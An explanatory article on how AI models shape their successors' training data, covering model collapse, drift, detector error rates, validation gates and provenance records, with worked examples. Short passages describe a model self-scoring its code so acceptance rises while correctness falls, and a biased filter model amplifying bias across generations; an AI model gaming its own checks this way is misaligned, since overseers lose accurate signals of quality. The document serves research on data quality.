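# Feedback loops in which AI models shape their successors' data, and the validation gates meant to prevent drift

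## How one model's output becomes the next model's data

A language model is a computer program that learns to write by processing a very large amount of text. For most of the technology's history, people wrote nearly all of that text. Models now write some of it, and they also label, rank and select material that developers use to build later models, so one model's habits and errors can pass to the next. Each turn of this feedback loop is called a generation. People who maintain the data worry about drift, which is change in the data over generations that no change in the world explains. Their usual defence is a validation gate, a test that each candidate item must pass before it joins the data.

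### How a model learns, and what it looks up

A model learns from a body of data called its training corpus. In the first and longest phase, pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT’s goblin problem* quotes OpenAI's example, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next word slightly more probable. Over a whole corpus, whatever is common in the text becomes probable in the output. The procedure does not check whether a sentence is true or whether a person wrote it.

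Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, often examples of good answers for the model to imitate. Sharon Zhou contrasts this with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and receives a signal about which were better or worse.

Preference training builds on such better-or-worse judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see several answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices as a numerical score, r. Developers then adjust the language model to maximise

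average r − β × (distance from the starting model),

where β sets how heavily the procedure penalises straying. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, give the known solution: the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). So preference training mostly reweights what the model could already write. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model.

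Rejection sampling is a simpler method that contains the whole loop on a small scale. Developers generate many answers from a model, score them, and fine-tune on those that score well. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* places this method between reward models and full reinforcement learning.

A model can also consult documents while it answers, a process called retrieval. These documents form its grounding store, which may be a search index, an encyclopedia or a saved memory. Software turns the user's question into a search, fetches the passages that match best, and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model then writes its answer as a continuation of that text. Retrieval does not change the model's weights.

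### One turn of the loop

A generation runs through five steps.

1. Developers train a model on the present corpus, or connect it to the present store.
2. The model makes contributions. These include text, and also labels, rankings, edits and selections.
3. A person, a program or a model decides which contributions to keep.
4. The kept contributions join outside data, meaning data whose content people, instruments, experiments or program runs have settled.
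5. The next model learns from the mixture or consults it.

In one line:

next data = (1 − a) × outside data + a × gated output of the present model

The letter a stands for the share of the mixture that comes from the model. There is no loop when a = 0, and each model learns only from its predecessor when a = 1. Ferbach and colleagues write the same equation using λ, the ratio of model data to outside data, so a = λ/(1 + λ).

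The outside term keeps the data tied to the real world, so what goes into it needs care. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) treats the choice of which original or authenticated data to retain as a design decision in its own right. Data labeled "human" may also come from a model. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that multiple contractors helping to improve OpenAI's models lost the work because they had used AI to do it. Their contributions would have been counted in the outside term, although they belonged in the term for model output.

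"Gated output" has a precise meaning too. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, write p(x) for the probability that the model produces item x and r(x) for the probability that the gate accepts it. (This r is an acceptance rate, not the reward score above.) The accepted items then follow the distribution

q(x) = p(x) × r(x) / Z,

where Z is the overall acceptance rate. A gate can thus change how common things are among the model's outputs, but it cannot add anything that the model never produces. And if r is the same for every item, it cancels against Z, and the gate has no effect on the proportions however many items it throws away.

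Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of outside documents have a certain trait, that each model reproduces its data faithfully, and that the gate accepts documents with the trait twice as often as the rest. With the gate's bias fixed, the trait's eventual share depends on how much of the mixture models supply. If they supply a fifth, the trait settles at about 2.6 per cent. If they supply half, it settles at about 10.5 per cent. If they supply everything, the odds of a document having the trait double each generation, so its share keeps rising towards 100 per cent and reaches about 95 per cent after ten generations.

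Real pipelines are more complicated than a single chain of models. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (2024) uses a more general mixture in which the outputs of all earlier models stay in the data alongside the original material. Developers may start each new model from the same unmodified base, so that only the data carry anything forward, or they may continue from the previous model's weights. *SIGMA* (2026) runs both versions to separate what the data pass on from what the weights pass on.

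### Two channels

Model output reaches later models through training or through grounding, and the two differ most in how to undo a mistake. Training spreads a document's influence across a vast number of weights and mixes it with the influence of everything else, so nobody can simply delete the document from the weights. The dependable remedy is to remove it from the training data and retrain from a point before the model saw it, which is expensive. With a grounding store, an editor can correct or delete the document, and the next answer will draw on the updated store.

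OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors more and more often. Training of GPT-5.5 had already begun by the time staff found the cause, so their corrections to the reward and the training data came too late for that model. They added an instruction to the text that the model reads when it runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Like a grounding store, the instruction works through what the model reads, and it is just as easy to reverse. The habit remained in the weights, and users who want the goblins back can run a command, published by OpenAI, that launches Codex without the instruction.

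Content moves between the channels. A model-written encyclopedia article can be a reference for one model and training text for another. When an editor deletes a false document, answers that models have already based on it remain wherever people saved them.

### What moves the data

Sampling loss is the disappearance of rare content because each generation sees only a finite sample of the last. If a phrase belongs in one document out of 10,000 and a model reproduces this rate perfectly, there is still a 37 per cent chance that 10,000 documents written by the model will not contain it. A successor trained only on documents without the phrase cannot recover it. This loss happens by chance, even if nobody prefers other content. *Model collapse*, the usual name for the degradation of models under repeated training on model output, often refers to losses of this kind, though definitions vary.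 According to the summary of earlier work in *Break Step* (2026), errors build up over generations, the part due to finite samples builds up more slowly when the samples are larger, and the errors stay bounded if the real data remain in the training set.

A model's own tendencies can shift the data even when samples are unlimited. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives an example with photographs of female healthcare workers in which doctors and nurses look alike. In the existing data, 67 per cent are tagged "nurse". A classifier that always outputs the likelier label tags every new photograph "nurse", because that gives it the best chance of being right on each one. When the old and new data are mixed in equal parts, the share tagged "nurse" drifts to 83 per cent, although the workforce has not changed. A model that tagged a random two thirds of the new photographs "nurse"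 would make more mistakes but keep the share at about 67 per cent.

Selection is the shift in the data caused by which items are kept. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each prompt, and Ferbach and colleagues point out that only the pictures users chose to enlarge went into JourneyDB, a public dataset. Selection need not do harm, because a person who picks one picture in four adds information the generator lacked about what somebody liked. Whether the data end up representing the world more accurately depends on what the chooser knows about the world.

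OpenAI traced ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins to a reward used to train its optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets that the company audited. The personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions. Creature words also spread at nearly the same relative rate in answers without the personality, and OpenAI found many of them in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. OpenAI explains this as a loop in which the reward makes the tic more common, some of the outputs containing it become fine-tuning examples, and the next model produces it more readily. The evidence for the reward's role is good, but it is thinner for the last steps because OpenAI reported no comparison run without the reused outputs to show how much they added.

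The goblins are also an example of model-internal content, which is content supported only by the earlier outputs or built-in tendencies of the models in the loop. They trace back to a scoring rule, not to a fact about anything. Model-internal content is not necessarily false, and drift can occur without it. For example, if a model filters human writing and keeps only formal text, the corpus becomes more formal even though people wrote every sentence in it.

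The right fix depends on the cause. A larger sample reduces sampling loss, but it would not help in the nurse or goblin cases.

### An early case for watching the data

Taori and Hashimoto described the concern for text and images from the internet, where model outputs replace human annotations as the source of supervision, and asked when the resulting bias stays bounded. Quintin Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler approached the same concern from AI safety. Their research agenda, which dates from the time of GPT-4, covers AIs that improve themselves or their successors by changing either the training algorithms, in which they include architectures and optimizers, or the training data. They tentatively judged changes to the data to be riskier.

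Their main reason is that behaviour comes mostly from data. A new architecture may change how well a model learns, but it seems unlikely to make the model more hostile or biased, whereas a new corpus easily could. They added that new architectures seem unlikely to break existing alignment techniques such as RLHF. They also argued that models at the time were far from human level at AI research but already at or above it in many simple data-curation tasks. That comparison has become less persuasive as models have taken on more of the research, but the argument about behaviour does not depend on it.

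The goblins fit the argument, although they came from a reward, which one might class as part of the algorithm rather than the data. Pope and his co-authors anticipated this difficulty in a footnote about the human brain, where they describe inborn reward circuitry as closer to a function that labels data than to architecture. On that reading, a reward model counts as data, as does anything else that determines which outputs count as good.

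In one of their scenarios, the gate itself, a quality filter, produces the drift. A model cleans its own pre-training corpus by removing texts that it judges "factually implausible". It has a slight bias against some demographic group, so it removes favourable texts about the group slightly more often than hostile ones. The next model learns from the remaining texts, has a stronger bias, and cleans the corpus again.

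### What a gate is asked to do

A validation gate has a test and a verifier, which is the person, program or model that applies the test. A compiler that rejects broken code and an editor who checks a reference are both verifiers. The gate is meant to block false, broken or unsupported items and let sound ones through, including those that are rare or odd.

The verifier may itself be a model, closely related to the one that wrote the items. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them with a document it calls a constitution. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, Claude uses this document to write synthetic training data and to rank possible responses, and the results can be used to train future versions. Models also had some input into the document itself, since *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its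 authors. Models therefore contribute at each stage of the loop, but it is not closed, because people led the writing of the constitution and Anthropic also took advice from outside experts.

Song and colleagues compared fixed outside checks, such as compilation, with checks in which a code model scored its own programs. In the clearest failure of self-scoring, acceptance scores rose while correctness on benchmarks fell. Every regime of repeated training they tried, including those with fixed checks, ended below its starting point.

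Even an honest and independent verifier can miss drift, because it checks one item at a time and drift is a property of the whole collection. "Nurse" is a reasonable tag for each of those photographs, and a single goblin, as OpenAI remarked, could be "harmless, even charming". A gate could correctly pass every one of these items and the proportions would still shift. So the question is whether testing individual items can keep a dataset faithful to the real world when models write the items and may also run the test.

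## Tracing where model output enters the data

A validation gate can only test the data that passes through it, so anyone who maintains a dataset needs an inventory of the places where models contribute to it. Some model-written text arrives with ordinary web pages, including AI-written encyclopedias, and developers deliberately commission much more. Models also label, score and filter data, which changes the dataset without leaving a trace in the wording. Researchers have measured the model-written text on web pages several times, but far fewer public figures exist for the other routes, so the inventory will include some routes without an estimate of how much they contribute.

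### Model text on the open web

Developers take much of their web text from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives a large part of the public web about once a month. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 crawls and scored the text with Open Pangram, a model that rates writing from 0 (all human) to 1 (all AI). In the July 2026 crawl, 10 per cent of pages showed signs of AI authorship. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35 per cent did.

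The Pew Research Center, which published the study, says in its methodology that a page counts if it scores 0.2 or higher, so a person's own text can count if AI edited it substantially. Only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date in their code, and they are not a random subset, so the 35 per cent applies to dated pages, not to all new web pages.

Other studies measured AI text differently. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked only at new pages and judged each by its longest paragraph. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the digital marketing agency Graphite, covers new articles and generally counts one as AI only if it has more AI text than human text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated the share of AI-generated content among old and new pages in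 all languages, and corrected for the detectors' mistakes.

| Study | Pages | What counts as AI text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | Detector score of 0.2 or more | 10% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | Longest paragraph AI-generated or AI-assisted | about 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles and listicles, early 2026 | Mostly AI | 49.9% |
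| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited, after correction | about 24% |

Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* attributes most of the gap between Pew's and Graphite's estimates to their different samples. Pew's sample includes forums, homepages and category pages, where people have less reason to use AI than in articles.

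The trends differ too. Graphite's estimate of the AI share of new articles has stayed near 50 per cent since early 2025, which Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reported as a levelling off. But Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. If half of new articles continued to be AI-written, they would keep raising the share of all pages, but more slowly each year. If both measurements are right, the faster growth must come from something else, perhaps other kinds of pages or old pages rewritten with AI.

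The AI share of web text varies by site, so a developer's choice of sites changes how much of the mixture comes from models before any filter runs. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 11.6 per cent on the roughly 900 domains most central in the web's network of links, and at 27.5 per cent on the least central. It was 32.8 per cent on English-only pages and 17.0 per cent on pages without English. On .com sites it was 29.5 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent on .edu and .gov sites.

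AI text also differs in content. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages were 33 per cent more similar to one another in meaning than other pages, and that their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. They found no significant link between the amount of AI text and the rate of factual errors. These tests compare only 33 monthly samples, so they could miss a modest effect, and any other trend over the same months could produce a correlation. Still, the results suggest that anyone who checks the data only for false statements would miss much of the change.

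Developers filter what they crawl, so the share of AI text in a training corpus differs from its share of the web. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of machine-generated nonsense. The researchers searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public training corpus, and found one such page. FineWeb's language filter had scored it as English with a confidence of 0.985. When they ran archived maze pages through a reconstruction of FineWeb's pipeline, 3 per cent survived. That rate is low, but the pages were obvious gibberish, and a filter for surface quality has much less basis for rejecting fluent model text.

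### What a detector's flag is worth

Suppose that models wrote 100 of 1,000 pages, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of the model-written pages but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the human-written ones. It would flag 90 model-written pages and 45 human-written pages, so one in three flagged pages would be human-written. Deleting every flagged page would remove those 45 and still leave 10 model-written pages in the data.

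The total is easier to repair than the individual verdicts. The detector flagged 13.5 per cent of pages, and if its error rates are known,

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate),

which gives (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10.

The detector's error rates are hard to know. Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms on crawls from before 2022, when the web held very little model text. They had set Open Pangram's threshold to flag 1 per cent of human text in a benchmark, but on real web pages it flagged 4.5 per cent of the English-only ones and 28.5 per cent of the bilingual ones. The false alarms clustered by site, which suggests that page templates set off the detector. Open Pangram caught 72 per cent of AI text on one English benchmark, and Visokay and colleagues estimate that a fifth of bilingual pages contain AI text. If both figures hold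 for bilingual pages, about six in ten of those it flags are human-written.

Catch rates are even less certain. Dolezal and colleagues found that a commercial Pangram model made no errors on texts of more than 50 words, but they tested only 20 AI and 20 human texts at each length. On a harder benchmark of non-English text, Visokay and colleagues found that a later commercial version caught 70.8 per cent of the AI texts and the open model only 36.3 per cent. A test can also overstate a detector's accuracy if the detector was built using the training portion of the same dataset. Open Pangram scored almost perfectly on one such dataset, and counting that result would have lowered the estimated AI share of the web by roughly a fifth.

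The largest disagreement between the web counts is between Pew's 10 per cent and the 32.8 per cent of Visokay and colleagues. Both figures describe English pages of all ages in Common Crawl, and both rely on Open Pangram. Detector error does not explain the gap, since correcting for a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and a catch rate of 72 per cent raises Pew's figure only to about 13 per cent. The rest may come from the cutoffs or from the text each team gave the detector. Pew used all of a page's body text, while Visokay and colleagues stripped out menus and dropped short pages. Nobody has run both methods on the same pages, so anyone who needs this number for a particular corpus should measure it there.

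A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The later commercial Pangram model missed 36 per cent of the texts that the open one had missed, but only 4 per cent of those the open one had caught. Visokay and colleagues left the commercial model out of their estimate because including both would have counted much of the same evidence twice.

### Text that developers order

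Developers also deliberately generate text for training, called synthetic data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes pipelines that produced about 10 trillion synthetic tokens (words or pieces of words) for pre-training. Four of the models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. If each synthetic token went into that corpus once, models wrote nearly half of it. According to the report, open releases disclose such pipelines less often than any other part of model development, so its figure shows what is feasible but may not be typical.

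Much synthetic text is based on human-written documents. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes the simplest method, in which a model rewrites each document several times as an encyclopedia article. The rewrites averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for documents in the source corpus. Part of that difference is tighter wording, and part may be detail that never reaches the next model. If each document is rewritten ten times, its content, including any mistakes, appears eleven times in the data, counting the original.

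Other developers use similar methods. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports rephrasing "at scale" for two models trained on more than 30 trillion tokens. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists code summaries, translations between programming languages, tests and commit messages (programmers' notes on their changes), all derived from real code. It also lists synthetic questions and answers, code reviews and explanations. Someone can check a translated program by running it and comparing its results with the original's, but can't check an explanation of the program's purpose this way.

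Developers also reuse each other's datasets. About 70 per cent of the 12.5-trillion-token corpus in *Motif 3* (2026) comes from a collection that NVIDIA released. Motif 3's data therefore includes any synthetic text in that collection and reflects any filtering NVIDIA did. An inventory that lists only the models a developer ran itself would miss both.

### Labels, ratings and decisions

When Claude ranks responses for its successors' training, or a contractor lets AI do the rating, the dataset may look the same as one that people labelled. Counting tokens also understates the model's influence. A label or preference judgment may be a single word, but it can decide between two long answers and affect a great deal of training.

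Model output can also enter the data as an example of what to avoid. Two of the smaller K2-Horizon models tended to fall into repetitive loops, so their developers collected preference pairs from the models' own looping outputs and used them to train the models not to loop. If a record labels such text only as "model-written", someone reading it can't tell whether training pushed towards the text or away from it.

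Model influence is even harder to see in quality filters. A developer asks a large model to rate a sample of web pages, for instance by how useful they would be to a student. Running that model over billions of pages would cost too much, so the developer trains a small classifier to predict its ratings, scores the whole crawl with it, and keeps the pages above some cutoff. The large model's ratings therefore determine which human-written pages stay in the data, although the model wrote none of them. The classifier also adds errors, because it may learn that long sentences or textbook headings go with high ratings and reward those features instead of quality.

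Suppose people wrote every page in a crawl, 10 per cent of the pages are informal, and the filter keeps 10 per cent of the informal pages and 30 per cent of the rest. The informal share of the corpus falls to 3.6 per cent, but even a perfect AI detector would find nothing because the corpus contains no model text. If the pages do include model text, the rater may also show self-preference, a tendency to score its own kind of writing above equally good alternatives.

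Strict filtering also has practical drawbacks, whether a person or a model does the rating. Laguna's developers first used a filter that aggressively removed noisy pages, but training then repeated the most valued parts of the corpus too often. They switched to a looser filter that kept more variety. They wanted to train better models on a large budget, but a looser filter also reduces the influence of any one rater's taste.

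Models also affect the larger decisions about their successors. K2-Horizon's developers chose the proportions of their data by using small experiments to predict how full-sized models would score on benchmarks. A source that helped on those benchmarks got a larger share of the data, whether or not they measured what it was good for. In the final stage of its training, the smallest K2-Horizon model learned from several teacher models. Nobody can express such influence as a percentage of tokens, so the inventory should name the decision and the model that informed it.

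### Why authorship is the wrong test of origin

Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Axios that models owe their abilities to information that people put on the web without models' help. That is a reason to worry about the model-written text in such an inventory, but not enough reason to remove all of it, because a text's content often comes from a source other than the person or model that chose the words.

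*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites an estimate that language models processed at least 13.5 per cent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. If a researcher has a model polish the report of a clinical trial, the wording is partly the model's, but the result still comes from the patients. A journalist who repeats a chatbot's invented statistic, by contrast, produces human text that contains a model's claim. Liapis and Panagopoulos call this the "laundering of provenance", because readers lower their guard when they see a human source. Because a detector looks at style, it may flag the trial report and miss the invented statistic.

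Gwern's *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* makes the fullest case for keeping model text. It argues in part that old outputs may preserve information that exists nowhere else. For example, a user might have a model search a private database and then publish a blog post based on the results, and that post may be the only information from the database that later models see. Gwern also says that OpenAI has deleted GPT-3's original training data, so that model's outputs may reflect books that its successors were never trained on.

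People also add information when they handle model output. Someone who picks the best of 1,024 samples supplies up to 10 bits of information, and a reader who points out an error supplies something more valuable. Model text can also store the results of computation. If a language model plays chess with the help of the chess engine Stockfish, the game record contains moves the model could not have found alone, and a later model can learn from them without repeating the search. Gwern thinks a model should be able to recognize older models' mistakes so that it does not treat them as fact.

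Most of these cases are outside data in a model's wording, because a user, a reader or a program run determined what matters. The argument is weaker where Gwern lets other language models do the selecting. If the selecting model is part of the loop, those 10 bits reflect a model's preferences. Gwern also says that model-collapse results don't apply to any real training of language models, because nobody throws away all the real data. That may be true of collapse in the strict sense, but drift can occur even when real data is kept. In Taori and Hashimoto's example, the share of "nurse" tags rose even though the original labels still made up half of the data.

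Gwern hedges the essay's title with "can be" and allows that a random GPT-3 output may be useless on average. A blog post based on a private database may look exactly like one that a model made up. To keep the first and drop the second, anyone filtering the data needs to know how each was produced.

### What a provenance record needs

A provenance record travels with an item and documents its history. Dolezal and colleagues suggest cryptographic proof that a person produced a text. This would help establish who wrote the text but not where its content came from, because an article by a journalist who repeated a statistic invented by a model would still pass.

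*Think Twice* (2026) shows a basic form of record-keeping. Its developers divided a corpus of about 805 billion tokens into 806 files and gave each a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The hashes can prove which files a model trained on. But each file holds about a billion tokens, so its hash cannot tell a keeper where any one document came from. A record that can answer that question needs these fields for each item:

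- The hash of the exact text, its address and the time of capture. *Anti-AI in the Wild* could match the nonsense page in FineWeb to an archived copy because the timestamps agreed to the second.
- Every person or model that wrote or edited it, with the model's version. The field should also give the basis for this, such as a log, the writer's own statement or a detector's score.
- What settled each important claim or label: a measurement, an experiment, a program run, a user's statement, an earlier document, or only the model.
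- The hashes of the documents it derives from and what was done to them, such as translation or rephrasing. With this, a keeper can count a page and its ten rewrites as one source.
- Each label, preference and quality score, with the version of the model or the identity of the person who gave it, the instructions they followed and the cutoff.
- The training runs and grounding stores that used the item, how often, and whether as an example to imitate or to avoid.

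Each filter needs its own record, including a random sample of the pages it rejected and their scores. In the earlier example, people can interpret the 3.6 per cent of informal pages only if they can compare it with the 10 per cent that went in.

For most old web pages, the author and origin will have to be recorded as "unknown". A keeper should leave those entries unchanged and store any detector score separately. If detector flags were used to fill them in, a third of the pages labeled "model" would be human-written at the error rates in the worked example.

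## Predicting what is lost when nothing is checked, and how much outside data prevents it

Even a keeper with a complete inventory has to predict how model output will change the data. Prediction is easiest when nobody checks the output, or when the gate accepts every kind of item at the same rate. Selection then has no effect, but sampling loss and the models' own tendencies still change the data. Outside data counteracts both, but researchers disagree about how much a corpus needs.

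### Rare content goes first

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) studies this loss using n-gram models, which predict a word by counting what followed the previous few words in the corpus. These models are much cruder than modern language models, but Riis could calculate their behaviour exactly. In each generation, the model counts the word sequences in the corpus, then generated text replaces some fraction of the corpus. Riis uses "drift" in the narrower sense from genetics, to mean only the loss caused by sampling.

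If the model draws single words at random and replaces the whole corpus, the process matches the Wright–Fisher model, which describes how gene variants come and go by chance in a small population. A word's expected share stays the same from one generation to the next. Its actual share varies around that value with variance

μ(1 − μ) / M,

where μ is the present share and M is the number of words generated. With a million words, something that makes up 30 per cent of the text typically moves by about 0.05 percentage points per generation.

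The chance of losing an item in a single generation is 37 per cent with one expected copy, 5 per cent with three, and about 1 in 22,000 with ten. But the number of copies changes randomly from one generation to the next, so over twelve generations the chance of loss is about 86 per cent for an item that starts with one copy and 23 per cent for one that starts with ten.

Riis ran the loop for twelve generations on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using a model that predicts each word from the previous two. When generated text replaced the whole corpus each time, 47 per cent of Conan Doyle's vocabulary survived, 45 per cent of Austen's and 41 per cent of Darwin's, but only 17 to 21 per cent of their three-word sequences survived. When it replaced half of the corpus each time, more than 80 per cent of the vocabulary remained. In Riis's theory, however, the fraction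 replaced changes only the speed of the loss, not its end point.

Phrases disappear faster than words because a phrase survives only if all its words recur in the same order. When the model no longer has a record of a two-word context, it falls back on a single-word context that many other phrases share. The text stays fluent but becomes more generic. Counting only the surviving vocabulary therefore underestimates the loss.

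Sampling loss occurs regardless of quality. Riis added rare spelling variants to Austen's text and ran the loop again. Many of the variants disappeared and the standard spellings became more common, but rare correct words disappeared too.

### What happened to language models

The best-known experiment is by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They define model collapse as a degenerative process in which models' output pollutes the next generation's training set, so that later models learn a distorted picture of reality. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare events. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and usually varies much less.

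They attribute collapse mainly to finite samples, but two other kinds of error can add to it. A model may be too simple for the data, like a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks. The training procedure may also favour some answers for reasons unrelated to the data.

If sampling is the only source of loss and no outside data arrive, one item provably ends up filling the whole dataset. Each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. If each generation instead fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous generation, the curve's spread provably shrinks to zero, while its expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

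Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and a set of Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned the model on the articles and had it continue each passage of 64 tokens with another 64. These continuations became the training data for the next generation. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on real text. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. It then rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations trained without any of the original text, but only slightly when each generation's training data included a random 10 per cent of the original. By the ninth generation without original text, a prompt about church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

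The runs that kept 10 per cent of the original text also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of keeping that text. The jackrabbits are also not an example of sampling loss alone, because the model wrote its continuations with beam search, which looks for highly probable text instead of sampling from all the possibilities. This gave common content an advantage beyond chance. When the researchers penalised repetition, perplexity roughly doubled compared with the original.

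### A chain of learners converges to its own prior

Research on how languages change as one generation learns from another gives the clearest account of where a model's own tendencies lead. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses a chain in which each learner learns from data the previous learner produced.

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis, and updates it with data to get a posterior. Suppose each learner samples one hypothesis from its posterior and uses it to generate data for the next learner. After enough generations, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis equals that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw. In the words of *Language evolution by iterated learning with Bayesian agents*, the transmitted information will "ultimately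 come to mirror the minds of the learners".

Each learner draws a hypothesis given its predecessor's data, then draws new data given that hypothesis. The proof relies on the fact that this alternation is Gibbs sampling, a method for drawing from a joint distribution, in this case of hypotheses and data. In that joint distribution the hypotheses follow the prior, so the learners' hypotheses converge to the prior. The result requires that all learners share the prior, that each sees only its predecessor's data, and that the chain can reach every hypothesis.

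A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that 30 per cent of statements about some matter should be "yes". Each learner has the prior Beta(8,2), which is equivalent to having already seen eight "yes" statements and two "no" statements, so its mean is 80 per cent. Each learner then sees 40 statements. If k of them are "yes", its average belief is

(8 + k) / 50.

The first learner's 40 statements come from the world and contain 12 "yes" statements on average, so its expected belief is 20/50, or 40 per cent. It draws a belief from its posterior and writes 40 statements for the second learner. These contain 16 "yes" statements on average, which brings the expected belief to 24/50, or 48 per cent. In general,

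next belief = 0.16 + 0.8 × present belief.

The expected belief is 64 per cent after five generations and 75 per cent after ten, and approaches 80 per cent. This happens even though every learner reasons correctly and the facts don't change. Any one chain keeps fluctuating around 80 per cent, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

If each learner saw 400 statements instead of 40, the expected belief would still approach 80 per cent, but the remaining gap would halve every 28 generations instead of every three.

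Outside data changes the destination. If ten of the 40 statements in each generation come from the world, the expected belief settles at 55 per cent. If all 40 do, it stays at 40 per cent, because every learner is then in the position of the first. With x outside statements per generation,

settled belief = (8 + 0.3x) / (10 + x).

In the long run, the average belief is the same as that of a learner who saw only the x outside statements, so the model-written statements don't affect it. Each generation needs 90 outside statements to get within five percentage points of the truth, however many the model adds.

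Real language models do not use an explicit prior, but their architecture, training procedure and starting weights play a similar role by making some answers easier to learn than others. The way a model chooses its answers also affects the outcome. If each learner always adopted its most probable belief, instead of drawing one at random, the chain would move to 87.5 per cent, the peak of the prior. Experiments on chains of people who learned numerical relationships from one another's answers have supported the theory's main prediction.

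### When a model's bias grows

A keeper usually cannot write down a model's prior but can measure how far the model's output departs from its training data. Taori and Hashimoto based their condition for stability on this gap. For a chosen measure of bias, such as the share of women whom a model tags as nurses, a model is "uniformly faithful" with error δ if its average bias differs by at most δ from that of any dataset it might learn from. If people add m new labels per round and the model adds k, the bias never moves further from the human-labelled data than

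δ × (m + k) / m.

Each model adds its own error δ to the bias it inherits. If a is the share of new data that models supply, a fraction a of the resulting bias goes back into the data. The total bias is therefore at most δ(1 + a + a² + …) = δ / (1 − a). If δ is one percentage point, the limit is two points when models supply half of the new labels and ten points when they supply nine tenths.

The formula gives an upper limit on the bias but does not predict its size. The classifier that tagged every ambiguous photograph "nurse" has an error of 33 points, since its data contained 67 per cent nurses. If the model supplies half the labels, the limit is about 67 points, but the share of nurses can rise by only 33, so the limit rules nothing out. A model that samples its labels in the right proportions has an error near zero, so its bias stays small even if it supplies many of the labels.

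The experiments covered three settings. With CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, the bias stayed within the predicted limits even when the mix of labels was deliberately skewed. In a task where the model labels who is doing what in a picture, the initial error was large and gender bias rose quickly. In text generation, toxicity and repetition increased, but less with sampling than with beam search. This supports the suspicion that beam search contributed to the jackrabbit output.

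They also found that overfitting the model, so that it reproduced its training set closely, made toxicity and repetition much more stable under beam search. Overfitting is normally a fault, so a method that keeps a dataset stable may not make the model more useful.

The proof assumes that people's labels keep coming from the same distribution, that the photographs do not change, and that δ does not increase as the dataset grows. It measures distance from the human labels, so any bias already in those labels is part of the standard.

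The formula depends on the share of outside data, while the Beta example depends on the amount. The prior in that example counts for only ten statements, so enough outside statements can outweigh it. But a classifier that always chooses the likelier label is just as biased after a million examples as after a thousand. A keeper should therefore check whether a model's error shrinks with more data. If it does not, more outside data will help only if the outside share rises.

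### Replacing old data or keeping it

Shumailov and colleagues' theorems assume that each generation discards earlier data, but developers can keep it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) focuses on this difference.

Suppose a model only estimates an average, and each new batch of data adds a random error of the same typical size. If each generation learns only from the latest batch, the variance of the estimate keeps growing, and after ten generations it is ten times what it was after one. If each generation learns from all the batches so far, the tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the data, and its error adds only a hundredth as much variance as the first. The total variance is then proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, so it never exceeds about 1.64 times what it was after one generation.

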